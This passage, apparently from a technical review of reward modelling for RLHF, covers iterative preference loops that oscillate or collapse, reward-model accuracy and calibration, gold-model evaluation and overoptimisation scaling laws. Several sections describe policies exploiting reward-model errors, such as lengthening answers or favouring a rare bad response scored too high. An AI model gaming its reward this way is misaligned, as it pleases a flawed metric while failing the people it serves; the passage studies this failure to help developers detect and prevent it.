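Other methods use the new responses without asking a judge. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to help sort them into good and bad. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. Such updates can adapt the reward model to new text, but they add no evidence of what judges prefer. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind, which generates ten responses, groups them by meaning, and treats one from the largest group as preferred. It did worse than PPO in three of four settings, although they had to write their own implementation.

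Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train the reward model's representations so that labelled and unlabelled texts are hard to tell apart. They bound the error on the unlabelled texts by the error on the labelled texts plus a term proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far one must move to match the other. Their method raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when preferences were transferred from English to other languages. The approach could be risky when the policy has changed, because the new policy's responses may differ from the old one's mainly in quality, and a representation that hides this difference would remove what the reward model needs to measure.

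### Loops that feed on their own output

Chen and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of training can oscillate or collapse. In their model of the loop, a fraction λ of the responses shown to judges comes from the current policy π_t, and the rest comes from a fixed distribution. A second parameter, α, determines the reference for the next round, which is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α). The reference stays fixed when α = 0 and becomes the current policy when α = 1.

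Their condition for oscillation concerns IPO with three responses that form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, where each beats the next with probability ½ + a. If the original reference and the fixed distribution are both uniform, so is the balanced policy. It is unstable when

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

The policy then shifts towards the response that beats its current most likely one, but by the time it has shifted, a different response has the advantage. With win rates of 75%, β = 0.1 and a fixed reference, this happens when more than 69% of the responses come from the current policy. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for any preferences, the loop converges if α + λN/(2β) is below 1, where N is the largest singular value of the table of win rates minus ½. In this example, that guarantees convergence when up to 46% of the responses come from the current policy.

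When preferences have no cycles, the policy collapses further the more the reference moves. Suppose each round adds the same amount u to log(π/π_ref), as DPO does under the Bradley–Terry model. If the new reference keeps a fraction α < 1 of the previous total, the total settles at u/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, the final policy is the one a single round would produce with β one-tenth as large. At α = 1, the total keeps growing. For IPO, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy at α = 1 converges to the single best response if preferences satisfy a slightly stricter version of strong transitivity. Making the fixed data more diverse doesn't prevent this.

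They ran the loop on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on several attributes. For each pair of responses, they picked one attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a win rate. This produced 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with strongly transitive ones. Raising α or λ/β increased the average oscillation in the cyclic sets and reduced the policies' entropy in the transitive sets. The experiment iterates the formula on four responses and doesn't train a language model. Choosing attributes at random also makes cycles more likely.

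Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that something similar happens with language models. When each round started from the previous policy and used it as the reference (α = 1), overoptimised policies became less varied and didn't recover. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice. Ackermann and colleagues also replace the reference completely, but they used at most five stages. The win rate had nearly levelled off, rising only from 74.4% to 74.9% in the last stage.

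### Accuracy on the current policy's pairs

The simplest test of a reward model is how often it picks the response the judge preferred, on pairs kept out of training. If those pairs are a random sample of the original dataset, the test measures accuracy on the old policy's responses. To measure accuracy on the current policy's responses, the developer has to draw new pairs from that policy and have them labelled.

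Accuracy on the policy's own pairs and accuracy on a benchmark can rank reward models in opposite orders. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model only on pairs from the starting policy and another only on pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The first was right on 66.0% of the policy's pairs and 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs, while the second was right on 58.7% of the policy's pairs and 76.2% of the UltraFeedback pairs. A benchmark that resembled UltraFeedback would rank the second model higher, even though it is worse at judging this policy's outputs.

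Even a perfect reward model can't predict every human label, and it is wrong most often when two responses are close in quality. As a policy's responses become more alike in quality, the reward model's accuracy can therefore fall even if the model hasn't become worse. Having two judges label the same pairs shows the highest accuracy possible. For InstructGPT's labellers, the limit would be roughly 84%, the preference rate estimated from how often they agreed.

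### Calibration of predicted preference rates

Calibration depends on the gap between two scores, not just their order, which is all that accuracy measures. To test calibration, the developer groups pairs by predicted preference rate and compares that rate with how often judges chose the higher-scored response in each group. One label per pair is enough because the observed rate is an average over many pairs.

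Suppose judges choose the response the model favours in only 65% of the pairs for which it predicts 80%. A rate of 80% corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39 and a rate of 65% to 0.62, so the model's gaps are about 2.2 times too wide. If this holds in every group, training on these scores has the same effect as dividing β by 2.2, and dividing the scores by 2.2 corrects the scale. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models this way, choosing the factor that gave the lowest loss on pairs with known preference rates. A single factor isn't enough if the error differs between groups, or between old and new responses.

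A reward model that gives every response the same score is useless but can still be calibrated, because it predicts 50% for every pair, which is correct on average if the order of the responses is random. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to identify the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. Because the benchmark has an answer key, this result is about how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, not how well it matches the rates at which people disagree.

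### A stronger reward model as the judge

Testing a policy at many stages of training takes more judgements than most developers can collect from people. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, then fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to those labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the gold model's score as optimisation proceeded.

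With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

d(A − Bd) for best-of-N sampling and d(A − B log d) for reinforcement learning,

where A and B depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at d = A/(2B) and d = e^(A/B − 1). The best-of-N formula, which they had chosen from data up to N = 1,000, also predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

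Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data didn't. The KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Their analysis also rules out independent normal noise as the explanation for the decline. If the learned reward were the gold reward plus such noise, selecting high scores would partly select for noise, but the gold reward would still rise on average. A decline requires errors that get worse among the highest-scoring responses, as in the example with long answers.

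Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the overoptimisation formula from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

A gold model makes methods easy to compare, but like the simulated judge in the PILAF experiments, it can't represent disagreement among people. It also can't reveal any flaws it shares with the reward model being tested.

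### Why the trained policy is the final test

Under distribution shift, a reward model with a small average training error can still lead to a policy with large *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. Ackermann and colleagues cite this theorem from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose the reference policy produces a terrible response once in a million times. The response's true reward is 5 below that of every other response, but the reward model scores it 2 above them and scores the others correctly. The average error over the reference policy's responses is only 0.000007. But at β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the learned reward produces the terrible response 99.8% of the time, as in the earlier example of a rare response with a reward advantage of 2.

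Razin and colleagues show that even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee fast learning. The policy gradient becomes small when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually produces. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the learned reward over the starting policy's responses. Dividing every reward gap by 1,000 leaves accuracy unchanged but makes this lower bound 100 times as large. Rescaling the rewards can undo this, but it doesn't help when the reward model separates only responses the policy rarely produces.

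To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with each of several reward models, after putting all the rewards on the same scale. One reward model ranked every pair correctly, but the gaps between its rewards had been deliberately compressed. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the compressed model was included, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

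Accuracy matters more in longer runs. With less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, and reaching a given true reward usually took a larger KL divergence. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, so a single leaderboard can't identify the best one for every developer. Best-of-N sampling, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

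Studies from 2026 confirm that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing a response. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. But one policy improved on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other's average score collapsed.

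Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the explanations. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the worse teacher gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the better one. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the models' explanations matched them, so these rates depend heavily on one model. A Bradley–Terry reward model can also choose correctly for an unsound reason, such as formatting, but it gives no explanation to check.

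Evidence is mixed on whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in PPO or best-of-N selection. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by benchmark score and by the quality of the policies that PPO trained with them. The rank correlation between the two was 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier personalisation benchmarks and 0.37 for its own. *PRMB* (2026) found a higher correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results, but it fell just short of statistical significance. That test also covered only counselling dialogues and scored the chosen responses by their similarity to a counsellor's reply.

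*Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat responses. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward partly by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. A developer can detect this kind of failure by doing a short training run from the policy that will be used, tracking response length, and having a separate judge compare responses from several points in the run.
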